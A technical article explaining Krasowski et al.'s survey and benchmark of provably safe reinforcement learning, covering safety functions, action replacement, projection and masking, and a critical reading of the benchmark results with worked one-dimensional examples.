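# Krasowski et al.'s survey and benchmark of provably safe reinforcement learning

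## What the survey covers and what must be in place before its methods apply

Provably safe reinforcement learning is a family of methods for ensuring that a learning controller never breaks a stated safety rule, either during training or in service. It combines reinforcement learning, which produces controllers that improve by trial and error, with formal verification, which proves mathematically what a system can and cannot do. The methods are mainly of interest for cars, drones, robots that work beside people, and other machines where one bad trial can injure someone.

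In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how useful the step was. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor between 0 and 1. The transition and reward functions are normally unknown to the agent beforehand, so it has to learn by trying actions, which standard algorithms choose partly at random. Because random trials are incompatible with safety guarantees, engineers still train agents for physical machines mostly in simulation,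 as Krasowski (2024) points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*.

Methods that remove this conflict accumulated over several years without a shared vocabulary, and their inventors rarely compared them with one another. The survey was meant to organize them. Its first version, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning: A Theoretical and Experimental Comparison*, appeared on 13 May 2022 and tested the methods on a single task, an inverted pendulum. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning: Conceptual Analysis, Survey, and Benchmarking*, in November 2023. The six authors, all at the Technical University of Munich, are Hanna Krasowski, Jakob Thumm, Marlon Müller, Lukas Schäfer, Xiao Wang and Matthias Althoff. They sort the methods by how they handle unsafe actions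 (replacement, projection or masking), add a second test task with a simulated quadrotor, and give advice on choosing a method.

Krasowski and Thumm's literature search found 620 papers, of which 160 survived screening and 47 entered the survey. Among works not tied to one application, the survey's overview lists nine on replacement, eight on projection and only three on masking besides Krasowski et al.'s own. The survey leaves out work that only verifies a policy after training has finished. It focuses on model-free algorithms, which learn without building or consulting a model of the system. Even with these algorithms, the safety check that runs alongside the agent needs a model.

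### Three degrees of safety

Safe reinforcement learning, broadly defined, extends well beyond those 47 papers. Krasowski and colleagues divide the field by how strongly its methods assure safety, and Krasowski's dissertation illustrates the division with a car that must reach a goal while another vehicle crosses its path.

Soft constraints make safety part of what the agent optimises, for example through a penalty for collisions or a limit on expected cost. They require no model of the system, which probably explains much of their popularity. But the agent can do anything early in training, and although it usually becomes safer, there is no proof that the trained agent is safe. In the dissertation's illustration, the car clips the other vehicle. Designers can also get the reward wrong, and even with a correct reward, an agent may fail in situations it didn't encounter in training.

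Probabilistic guarantees bound the chance of a violation. They suit cases where no firm limit on measurement errors or disturbances is known, and their model can come from sampled data. Hard guarantees exclude violations altogether, as long as their assumptions hold. In the illustration, a car with a hard guarantee slows down, lets the other vehicle pass and arrives later. The survey covers only methods with hard guarantees that hold during both training and use. Intended applications include driving, human-robot collaboration and energy grids.

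### The safety function and Proposition 1

Every method in the survey relies on a safety function φ(s, a), which returns 1 if action a is verified safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one. The actions it accepts in state s form the provably safe action set Aφ(s). This set is therefore a subset of the truly safe actions As(s), which are a subset of all actions A.

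The safe set Ss contains every state that satisfies the safety specification at that moment. The provably safe states Sφ are those that also have at least one provably safe action. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall half a metre away is in Ss because it has not yet hit anything, but it is not in Sφ because no action can prevent the crash.

Proposition 1 of the survey states that a system which starts in a provably safe state (one in Sφ) always has a sequence of provably safe actions that keeps it in Ss until the episode ends. The proof is by induction. The first state is in Sφ by assumption, so it has an action that the safety function accepts. Acceptance means that every next state the model allows is in Ss and has a provably safe action. The next state is therefore also in Sφ, and the argument repeats. (If the episode has a fixed length, the last state only has to be safe, since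 no action follows it.) The argument works for any accepted action, so safety doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned. It also doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, only on which next states are possible.

Whether an action is provably safe depends on whether the next state has a provably safe action, and so on without end. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this endless check. The first is to compute a control invariant set in advance. From any state in this set, some allowed action keeps the system inside the set, whatever the bounded disturbance. The run-time check then only has to confirm that all possible next states are in the set. The second is to predict the possible states for the proposed action followed by a planned sequence of further actions, and to check that they stay safe and end in a terminal set already known to be safe. The survey's benchmark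 uses the first method.

### A one-dimensional example

A system with one number as its state is enough to show the check at work. Let

next state = s + a + w, with |a| ≤ 0.5 and |w| ≤ 0.1,

where w is a disturbance that nobody controls, and let the safe set be |s| ≤ 1. The whole safe set is control invariant. If |s| is at most 0.9, the action 0 suffices, because the disturbance adds at most 0.1. If s lies between 0.9 and 1, the action −0.1 brings it back to 0.9 or below before the disturbance acts, and the mirror image holds on the negative side. With actions limited to 0.05 this would fail: a persistent disturbance would push the state outward by at least 0.05 per step, and no starting point would be safe for good.

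Suppose s = 0.7. The action 0.15 leads to 0.85, or 0.95 with the worst disturbance, so it passes. The action 0.25 leads to 0.95, or 1.05 with the worst disturbance, so it fails. In general, s + a has to stay between −0.9 and 0.9, so the provably safe actions at s = 0.7 are [−0.5, 0.2].

The example also shows that the agent must choose the "sequence" of actions in Proposition 1 one at a time, observing each new state before it acts. If the actions were fixed in advance, the uncertainty about the state would widen by 0.2 with every step and exceed the width of the safe set after eleven steps.

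For systems with many state variables the survey applies the same test in matrix form. It describes the possible next states as a zonotope, a symmetric shape with a centre c and a matrix G whose columns are the directions in which the state can deviate from c. The safe region is a set of linear inequalities Cx ≤ q. The zonotope lies inside the region exactly when

Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q,

where the bars take absolute values entry by entry and 1 is a vector of ones. The first term is the position of the centre against each boundary, and the second is the furthest that the deviations can reach towards it. In the example c = s + a and G = 0.1, and the two inequalities are s + a + 0.1 ≤ 1 and −(s + a) + 0.1 ≤ 1. These are the conditions from the last paragraph but two, and checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

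### What has to hold before the guarantee applies

The proof depends on what goes into the safety function. First, the model must be conformant, which means that its predictions include everything the real system can do. Suppose the true disturbance in the example reaches 0.15 while the model allows for only 0.1. At s = 0.7, the function accepts the action 0.2, and the state can reach 1.05. Overestimating the disturbance does not compromise safety, but it reduces performance. A model that allows for 0.2 rejects every action above 0.1, including the safe action 0.15.

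This also explains why disturbances have to be bounded. If w followed a normal distribution, any next state would be possible and the function could accept nothing, so a designer would have to settle for a probabilistic guarantee. Krasowski et al. note that a model of the controlled machine is often available, or engineers can estimate one from recorded trajectories. Other road users are harder to model because their next movements are so uncertain. One remedy is a deliberately crude model that overestimates what they can physically do. Verification then takes less computation, and the resulting behaviour is more cautious.

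The state must also be observed correctly. If a sensor reads 0.70 when the true value is 0.75, the action 0.2 can again lead to 1.05. The survey assumes full observability with bounded precision. A designer who knows that the reading is off by at most 0.05 can add this error to the disturbance bound, which lowers the largest accepted action at 0.70 to 0.15. Finally, the system must start in a provably safe state, because Proposition 1 gives no guarantee for a car that starts too close to the wall.

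### Ways to build the safety function

Several verification techniques can supply the check, and they differ in the systems they can handle and in how quickly they become unaffordable.

| Technique | What it handles | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Finite sets of states and actions; elaborate rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time | With the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
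| Theorem proving | Systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches | The survey gives no rate; people often have to guide the proof |
| Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability | Nonlinear systems under worst-case bounded disturbance | Exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Set-based reachability | Nonlinear systems with bounded uncertainty, including moving obstacles | Polynomially for common shapes such as zonotopes, with some loss of precision |
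| Invariant sets | Systems for which a control invariant set can be computed in advance | Cheap at run time; the advance computation is the hard part |

The entry for Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability is exponential because the technique solves a partial differential equation over a grid of states, treating control and disturbance as opponents in a game. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and ten need 10²⁰. But the technique can find the largest control invariant set, up to the error of the grid. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) write in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that sum-of-squares methods, which search for a polynomial that marks the edge of an invariant set, also scale poorly and often find sets much smaller than the largest one.

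In Krasowski's comparison, set-based reachability works with all three ways of changing an action and does especially well with moving obstacles, while model checking is the natural choice for complicated rules. It also seems that an overly cautious safety function can make an agent useless, even if the function takes little computation. In one of Krasowski's studies on urban driving, a conservative check for crossing intersections that ignored right of way markedly lowered the share of trips that reached their goal.

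### High-dimensional systems

Krasowski and colleagues say that many of these methods still can't handle systems with many state variables. Yun and colleagues address this problem with PS2-RL, a version of the look-ahead check described above that uses a learned policy to return the system to safety.

They begin with a small region around an equilibrium, such as steady hovering, where a simple linear controller provably keeps the system. They then train a backup policy to bring the system into that region quickly and safely. Its return is βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps, with β between 0 and 1, and zero if it never does. At run time, the software simulates the backup policy forward from the current state. All states from which the simulated path stays safe and reaches the region in time form a control invariant set, which is never written out explicitly. The backup policy needs no verification,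 because a poor one only makes this set smaller. Finally, the software makes the smallest change to the agent's action that satisfies constraints designed to keep a safe return to the region possible.

The theorem guarantees that, under any task policy, trained or untrained, every executed action respects the motor limits and the state is safe at every sampling instant. This extends to the time between samples if the control rate is fast enough and some smoothness conditions hold. The theorem assumes the certified region, a start inside the backup policy's set, and a known, deterministic model in which the control input enters linearly. The proof also requires the constraints to hold along the entire simulated path, but the software checks them only at a finite number of points.

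Yun and colleagues tested the method on a vehicle model with three state variables and on a quadrotor with ten, which had to follow a vertical loop that rose above a 3-metre ceiling. Over 10 training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, neither system broke its safety limits. Each decision for the quadrotor took 0.62 milliseconds. For the most computationally demanding step that depends on the number of state variables, computation grows with the cube of that number rather than exponentially. A conventional agent with a high penalty for violations was nearly as safe, with 99.9% safe episodes and a worst overshoot of 4 millimetres, but its tracking error was about twice as large and it had no safety proof. An agent trained with a soft constraint was safe in 58.6% of episodes.

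So the complaint about high-dimensional systems is weaker than it was in 2023, at least for systems with a very good model. The method handles ten dimensions partly by leaving out the disturbance w from the example above, so one simulated path shows exactly what the backup policy would do. If w were included, the software would have to follow a set of possible paths at every step, and the present theorem does not cover that case. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, perception-dependent constraints and trials on real hardware to future work.

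## Choosing how unsafe actions are changed: replacement, projection or masking

The survey describes three ways to handle actions that the safety function rejects. Action replacement substitutes a verified safe action for the rejected one. Action projection substitutes the closest verified safe action. Action masking lets the agent choose only from verified safe actions. All three provide the same guarantee, because Proposition 1 holds for any accepted action. They differ in how much they require from the safety function, how long they take to compute, and how much they distort the agent's choices.

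The one-dimensional system illustrates the differences. At s = 0.7, the provably safe actions are [−0.5, 0.2]. Suppose the agent proposes 0.4.

### Replacement

The executed action is

a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise,

where the replacement function ψ returns a verified safe action for state s. It takes no account of what the agent proposed. One common choice is to draw at random from the provably safe set, which in the example makes every action between −0.5 and 0.2 equally likely. The other is a failsafe controller, which has a fixed answer for each state, perhaps −0.5 here (the strongest push back towards the middle).

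Random sampling requires the whole set of safe actions. This set is easy to compute for a few discrete actions, but it may take too long to compute in real time for continuous ones, and then a failsafe controller is the only feasible option. The computation a failsafe controller needs doesn't grow with the number of actions. Designers often already have one. For example, the algorithm that computed the invariant set for the survey's benchmark also produced a controller that keeps the system inside that set. The survey also describes a compromise by Shao and colleagues, which samples several new actions near the rejected one, executes the closest that passes the safety check, and uses a failsafe action if none passes.

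A failsafe controller can make the motion jerky. In the example, a proposal of 0.19 goes through unchanged, while 0.21 turns into −0.5. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) warns that such switching can cause chatter when the agent keeps steering towards the boundary. A failsafe controller can also stall the task. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard for robot arms and found that success fell from 66% to 44% when the fallback only stopped the arm, which then got stuck beside obstacles. The paper's own fallback moves the arm away from obstacles instead, but on a real arm this sometimes ended in a loop, with the policy moving the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback moving it away again.

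Replacement also changes the decision process on which the agent learns. The survey's appendix works this out for any replacement rule. For an accepted action, the transition function T(s, a, s′) stays as it was. For a rejected action it becomes

T_r(s, s′) = Σ π_r(ã|s) T(s, ã, s′),

an average over the safe actions ã, weighted by the probability π_r(ã|s) that the rule picks each of them. (With continuous actions the sum becomes an integral.) The reward changes in the same way. Since the proposed action a does not appear on the right-hand side, all rejected actions in a state have identical consequences. With random sampling at s = 0.7, the average replacement is −0.15, so the state moves on average to 0.55 whether the agent proposed 0.21 or 0.5. Standard algorithms can learn on the altered process, but the best policy for it may propose unsafe actions on purpose, wherever the replacement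 happens to pay well.

### Projection

Projection solves an optimisation problem at every step:

minimise dist(a, â) over all â with φ(s, â) = 1.

If the agent proposes the action 0.4 and the closest safe action is 0.2, projection selects 0.2. Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions, which a discrete list such as "brake, change lane, keep going" often lacks. It also needs the safety condition in a form that a solver can handle quickly. When the constraints are linear in the action and the distance is Euclidean, the problem is a convex quadratic program, which solvers handle in polynomial time. Most designers obtain the constraints from a control barrier function or model predictive control.

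A control barrier function h(s) is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. For a system that moves according to ṡ = m(s) + b(s)a, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that at every state some allowed action satisfies

∇h(s)(m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes. Deep inside the region h may fall quickly, closer to the edge only slowly, and on the edge not at all. The survey prints the right side as α(h(s)), without the minus sign, which must be a slip. Without it, h would have to rise everywhere inside the region, and at the point where h is largest this is impossible, because the gradient there is zero.

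In the example, with one step as the unit of time, ṡ = a + w, and h = 1 − s represents the upper edge. Under the worst disturbance, h changes at the rate −a − 0.1. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes a ≤ 0.9 − s, which at s = 0.7 gives the earlier limit of 0.2. Choosing α(h) = h/2 tightens the limit to 0.05, while α(h) = 2h raises it to 0.5 and allows the proposed action of 0.4. That action is safe if the controller corrects itself continuously, but if it holds 0.4 for a whole step, the state can reach 1.2. A barrier designed in continuous time therefore may not keep the state safe on a digital controller.

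Barrier functions have a practical advantage when a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside the region, because h is negative there and the same condition forces h to rise again. With a single constraint and no limits on the action, the closest safe action has a closed formula. Real motors have limits, and Wang and colleagues note that these complicate the design. Finding h is usually the harder problem, especially among moving obstacles.

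Model predictive control builds the look-ahead check described earlier into the optimisation. Among all action sequences that stay safe and end in a control invariant terminal set, the solver picks one whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal, and the system executes only that first action. Suppose there is no disturbance and a designer has certified only |s| ≤ 0.5 as a terminal set. From 0.7, a two-step plan can go up by 0.3 to the edge of the safe region at 1 and then down by 0.5 into the terminal set, so projection changes a proposed action of 0.4 to 0.3. Planning ahead lets the system use the whole safe region even though the certified set covers half of it. If the solver finds no plan, the controller continues with the rest of the previous plan. Systems with disturbances need a robust version, and for high-speed systems this often works only with linear models. Krasowski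 and colleagues know of no straightforward way to include moving obstacles so that Proposition 1 still holds.

In theory, the projection problem always has a solution in a provably safe state, but Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could make it infeasible. They then had to reuse earlier solutions or call a failsafe controller. The projection can also become infeasible in the example if the actuator is weaker, with actions limited to 0.1. The only safe action at s = 1 is then −0.1, and if a rounding error puts the state at 1.0000001, no safe action exists.

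Projection also tends to lead to states where the set of safe actions is small. The action 0.2 takes the state from 0.7 to 0.9, or to 1 with the worst disturbance. At s = 1 the safe actions are [−0.5, −0.1], so the range has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.4 in one step. In Krasowski et al.'s experiments, a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left a very small safe set. They suggest projecting to a point some way inside the safe set, with a margin that the agent could learn. For now, they recommend projection mainly to those who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

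### Masking

For discrete actions, a mask sets the probability of every rejected action to zero and rescales the others:

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s), with the sum over all provably safe actions a′.

Suppose the policy gives four actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first is unsafe. Masking sets the first probability to 0 and divides the others by their sum, 0.5, which gives 0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second action is still twice as likely as the third. Random replacement would instead divide the unsafe action's 0.5 equally among the safe actions, giving them probabilities of roughly 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22, which weakens the agent's preferences among them.

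Masking requires the safety function to check every action in every state, so computation time grows linearly with the number of actions. The agent can also choose only from actions that have been verified as safe. If verification can confirm just one or two in time, the agent has almost nothing to explore.

Algorithms that learn a Q-function, an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward after action a, need a further change. They normally move Q(s, a) towards the target

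r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over all actions in the next state. With a mask it must run over the provably safe ones only. The agent never executes an unsafe action, so nothing corrects a wrong estimate for it. If r = 1, γ = 0.9, and an untried unsafe action has an estimate of 10 while the best safe one has 4, the ordinary target is 10 and the masked target is 4.6. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) applies the same restriction to exploration, exploitation and the maximum at the next state.

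Continuous actions have no list to cross out. When Krasowski and colleagues found no existing continuous mask, they proposed one that squeezes the full action range A into the provably safe set:

ã = (a − min A) · (max Aφ − min Aφ) / (max A − min A) + min Aφ.

Both sets must be boxes (intervals, in one dimension) with the same centre. In the example, the full range is centred on 0, so only [−0.2, 0.2] of the safe set is usable. The range shrinks to 40% of its width, so the proposal 0.4 becomes 0.16. A proposal of 0.1 becomes 0.04, even though it was already safe and replacement and projection would leave it unchanged. The agent can no longer brake hard, although all actions down to −0.5 are safe.

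Closer to the edge, at s = 0.9, the centred box contains only the action 0, and beyond that no centred box exists. At s = 1, every safe action is negative, so the formula has no box to map actions into. Projection can lead to this state, but masking alone can also lead to a state without a centred box. For example, from s = 0.7, the action 0.16 and the worst disturbance lead to s = 0.96. The system is still provably safe there, but it needs another method to choose the next action.

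### The distribution of executed actions

An untrained agent might propose all actions between −0.5 and 0.5 equally often. At s = 0.7, 30% of these proposals are unsafe, and replacement, projection and masking handle them very differently.

| Method | 0.4 becomes | 0.1 becomes | Executed actions for an agent that proposes everything equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | A random action in [−0.5, 0.2] | 0.1 | Spread evenly over [−0.5, 0.2] |
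| Failsafe replacement | −0.5 | 0.1 | 30% exactly −0.5, the rest spread over [−0.5, 0.2] |
| Projection | 0.2 | 0.1 | 30% exactly 0.2, the rest spread over [−0.5, 0.2] |
| Interval mask | 0.16 | 0.04 | Spread evenly over [−0.2, 0.2] |

Projection thus makes the agent explore the boundary of the safe set far more than its interior, and a failsafe controller makes it execute the failsafe action far more than other safe actions. Random replacement adds probability evenly across the safe set, which favours exploration. The interval mask keeps the shape of the agent's distribution but narrows it. Random replacement is less desirable after training. If a trained agent has settled on 0.4 in this state, random replacement executes a different action each time, while projection always gives 0.2 and the mask always gives 0.16.

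### Masks for safe sets that are not boxes

Boxes fit the set of safe actions poorly when the components of an action depend on each other. On a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, the sum of the two thrusts controls the climb and their difference controls the rotation, so the safe combinations form a slanted shape. The 2023 survey used a thrust and an angle as the two actions, which suits boxes better. With the two thrusts as actions, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Excluding the Irrelevant* that the search for a safe box often had no solution. They developed three masks that work with convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points.

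The ray mask draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the proposed action and shortens the distance in proportion:

ã = c + (λ_safe / λ_full)(a − c),

where λ_safe and λ_full are the distances from c, in that direction, to the boundary of the safe set and of the full action range. At s = 0.7 the centre is −0.15, so the proposal 0.4 becomes −0.15 + (0.35/0.65) · 0.55, or about 0.15. A proposal of −0.3 stays as it is, because on that side the safe set reaches as far as the full range, and braking at −0.5 is possible again. At s = 1, where the box formula failed, 0.4 becomes −0.125. If the safe set is a zonotope, each boundary distance takes a small linear program.

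With the generator mask, the agent chooses a vector of coefficients β, and the system executes the action c + Gβ, which is −0.15 + 0.35β in the example. Each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, so the possible actions form a zonotope. Once the safe set is available, this adds only one matrix multiplication. However, the number of columns in G has to stay fixed during training, and there are usually more columns than action dimensions, so different choices of β can produce the same action.

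The distributional mask is the continuous counterpart of the discrete mask. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and rescales it inside. No formula exists for sampling from the resulting distribution, so Stolz and colleagues sample with a random walk within the set, taking N³ steps for an action with N components. They also ignore how the rescaling factor changes during learning, which introduces an error into the updates.

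They tested the masks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, on four simulated tasks. In Seeker, an agent moves around an obstacle to a goal. Two tasks involve stabilising a quadrotor, one in a plane and one in three dimensions. In Walker2D, a two-legged robot has to walk, and the mask enforces a limit on total motor power that is unrelated to safety. The table gives the mean return per episode after ten training runs (higher is better).

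| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Too slow to test |

On the quadrotors, masking is hardly better than random replacement, which is much easier to build. The evidence for masking comes from the other two tasks, though the Seeker figures somewhat overstate its advantage. The replacement agent often reached the goal in training but mostly failed in the final test, which removed the randomness from its policy. The unmasked Walker2D score is so low because breaking the power limit ends the episode. Without any limit, PPO scored 2,178, only slightly more than the ray mask, but just 0.05% of its actions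 would have respected the limit.

A training run for Walker2D took 0.35 hours without a mask, 0.56 with the generator mask and 0.96 with the ray mask. Stolz and colleagues estimate 60 hours for the distributional mask. On the other tasks, most of the added time went into computing the safe set, which requires solving an optimisation problem at every step.

If the convex set contains only verified safe actions, all three masks keep the hard guarantee. But an agent facing an obstacle may be able to pass on the left or on the right, and any convex set that contains both options also contains the collision in between. In Seeker, the mask allows only movements that stay on the near side of a line touching the obstacle. Stolz and colleagues leave disjoint safe sets and learning algorithms other than PPO to future work.

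### Masking since 2024

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) extend the ray mask to a different kind of training in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulator directly calculates how the reward changes with the action, whereas ordinary algorithms estimate this from samples. The calculation passes through the safety method, so the method's output must change when the proposed action changes slightly. In the example, projection maps every action above 0.2 to 0.2, so changes above that value have no effect, while the ray mask passes on 54% of any change. Walter and colleagues adapted both methods and matched or exceeded the performance of unsafe training on three control tasks. Both methods keep the hard safety guarantee because they can only return verified safe actions, but they still require convex safe sets.

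Work on real robot arms has so far replaced the hard guarantee with a statistical one. X-Safe, the safeguard by Beaudin and colleagues, samples joint positions around the current one, tests them for collisions in a simulator and cuts away the regions with collisions until a convex safe region remains. A statistical test then shows, with at least 99.5% probability, that no more than 2% of this region is in collision. The ray mask starts from the arm's current position instead of the centre of the set, which leaves a command to stand still unchanged. This suits an arm among stationary objects, but in the one-dimensional example it would fail at s = 1, where standing still is unsafe.

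In simulation, an arm picking up cans among clutter succeeded in 73.3% of episodes without a safeguard and was in collision in 31.3% of time steps. With X-Safe, it succeeded in 66.4% of episodes and was in collision in 0.04% of steps. With RAIL, an earlier safeguard based on reachability analysis, the figures were 53.2% for success and 0.8% for collisions. X-Safe altered the action in 54% of steps, compared with 22.5% for RAIL, because its mask slows the arm down even when the proposed action is safe. On a real arm with an obstacle in its usual path, the policy without a safeguard hit something in all 25 runs. With X-Safe, it had no collisions in 25 runs, but success fell from 52% to 44% and the task took nearly twice as long. Beaudin and colleagues applied the mask only after training and expect that training with it would recover some of the lost performance.

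For discrete actions, *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) addresses cases where nobody can specify the mask by hand, for example because the agent sees only images. Its system learns to recognise which logical facts hold in an image, then rescales the probabilities as above. On 16 puzzle tasks, including Sudoku and graph colouring, the system broke a rule in 0.1% to 6.1% of training episodes, while ordinary PPO broke one in nearly every episode on most tasks. Because the system learns the mask partly from its own violations, it cannot guarantee that every action during training will be safe.

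## Training the agent and reading the benchmark results

When a safety method changes an action, the designer has to decide whether the agent should learn from the action it proposed or the one the system executed. Learning algorithms learn from records of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. Krasowski and colleagues call these records learning tuples and compare four versions.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the agent proposes 0.4 at s = 0.7, projection changes this to 0.2, and the disturbance is zero. The next state is then 0.9. The reward is minus the distance from 0, so the agent should steer towards the middle, and the penalty for an unsafe proposal is 0.5.

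| Learning tuple | State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Adaption penalty | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| Safe action | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Both | The agent learns from the adaption penalty record and the safe action record | | | |

The next state and the reward before any penalty always result from the executed action. If the agent proposes a safe action, replacement and projection do not change it, so all four versions are identical.

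The choice matters most for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from data that the current policy has just collected. PPO makes the recorded action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if worse. This assumes that the policy chose the recorded action, which is true for the naive tuple but not for the safe action tuple. If random replacement executes −0.45 instead of the proposed 0.4, the safe action tuple makes PPO adjust the probability of −0.45, which the policy may almost never choose, and the data contain no sign that proposing 0.4 was a mistake.

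Off-policy algorithms store old records and can learn from any of them, whichever policy chose the action. The safe action tuple is valid data for these algorithms because it correctly records what the action 0.2 does at s = 0.7.

When discrete actions are masked, the agent can only choose safe ones, so the naive and safe action tuples are identical. The continuous mask transforms nearly every action, which makes the safe action tuple inconsistent, so Krasowski and colleagues trained all masked agents with the naive tuple.

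### The design of the benchmark

Both tasks run in simulation. In one, the agent keeps an inverted pendulum upright. In the other, a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point. The quadrotor has six state variables (two positions, two velocities, tilt and its rate of change) and two actions (thrust and an angle). A bounded random disturbance acts on the quadrotor's acceleration.

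For each task, Krasowski and colleagues computed one control invariant set and used it with all three methods, so none of them benefits from a better safety function. They tested five combinations of algorithm and action type:

- TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose policy gives one fixed action per state, with continuous actions
- SAC, an off-policy algorithm with a deliberately random policy, with continuous actions
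- DQN, which learns a Q-function and picks the action with the highest value, with discrete actions
- PPO, once with continuous and once with discrete actions

Krasowski et al. trained each configuration ten times with different random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. The final scores come from 30 deployment episodes. The main comparison uses random replacement, and the appendix has results for a failsafe controller.

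### The published findings

No provably safe agent broke the safety specification during training or deployment. This follows from Proposition 1 whenever the simulated disturbance stays within the bounds that the safety function assumes, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation works.

With the naive tuple, replacement had the highest average reward across the five algorithms. For both replacement and projection, the adaption penalty gave the best reward and the lowest intervention rate (the share of steps in which the safety function altered the action). A simple constant penalty was enough. The reward curves exclude the penalty, so the comparison between tuples is fair.

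PPO performed much worse with the safe action tuple than with the naive tuple. On the quadrotor with random replacement, trained PPO agents using the safe action tuple still needed correction in 86% of steps with continuous actions and 82% with discrete ones, compared with 23% and 2% using the naive tuple. TD3 and SAC performed well with the safe action tuple, needing correction in 7% and 5% of steps.

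The survey also concludes that the safe action tuple helps projection. In the quadrotor's deployment scores, it helped only the three off-policy algorithms, whose scores rose by between 0.01 and 0.04. PPO's score with projection fell from −0.31 to −0.44 with continuous actions and from −0.34 to −0.44 with discrete ones.

### How firm is the ranking?

The results differ considerably between algorithms, which the average does not show. The table shows mean rewards on the quadrotor with the naive tuple, where values closer to zero are better. The last column gives the larger of the two methods' standard deviations.

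| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Lead of replacement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Average | −0.18 | −0.24 | 0.06 | |

Projection beat replacement for continuous PPO. Replacement's lead on average comes mostly from discrete PPO, and without that row the two averages differ by less than 0.02. Only for SAC is the gap clearly larger than the standard deviation. Some of the smaller gaps may still be real, because the standard deviation measures how much individual results vary, not how uncertain the mean is. But with ten training runs per configuration, a difference of 0.04 is weak evidence that one method is better.

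Of the three methods, masking scored best for TD3 (−0.16), second for discrete PPO (−0.25), and worst for continuous PPO (−0.43) and DQN (−0.15). The TD3 and continuous PPO scores come from the survey's simple interval mask, not the later convex masks.

The type of replacement also matters. With the naive tuple, the failsafe controller averaged about −0.23, practically the same as projection. The adaption penalty improved this to about −0.19 and improved random replacement from −0.18 to −0.16. The survey cites an energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues in which the failsafe controller did better than random sampling, so which of the two does better probably depends on the task.

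The agents without any protection are a poor basis for comparison. The three continuous ones had not learned to hover, and in deployment they scored between −0.86 and −0.90, with violation values of 0.94 to 0.96 (presumably the share of time steps outside the safe set). Discrete PPO without protection scored −0.11 with no violations, which equals the best result of any protected discrete PPO agent. The survey reports that agents with the adaption penalty outperformed the average baseline, but that average includes several failed agents.

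There is also a puzzle about the sign of the scores. The survey's reward formula for the quadrotor is

r = exp(−‖s − s*‖ − a small cost for the action),

where s* is the hovering state. This is always between 0 and 1, yet every quadrotor score is negative. A likely explanation is a missing −1 in front. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, print nearly the same formula for a similar quadrotor, but with the −1. All the survey's scores then fall in the right range, from −1 for a quadrotor far from its target to almost 0 for one that hovers perfectly. Stolz and colleagues also print the positive formula beside negative scores, and their worst agent scores exactly −1.00. If this explanation is right, the slip doesn't affect the ranking, because subtracting 1 from every step's reward shifts all the mean rewards equally.

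Masking's intervention rate is also not comparable with those of the other two methods. A mask acts at every step, so Krasowski and colleagues compare the average volume of the safe action set during an episode with its volume at the equilibrium. Under the printed formula, an agent that hovers perfectly would have a ratio close to 1. But masked TD3, with a score of −0.16, has a value of 0.03, while masked continuous PPO, with a much worse score of −0.43, has 0.57. The published numbers are therefore probably one minus the ratio.

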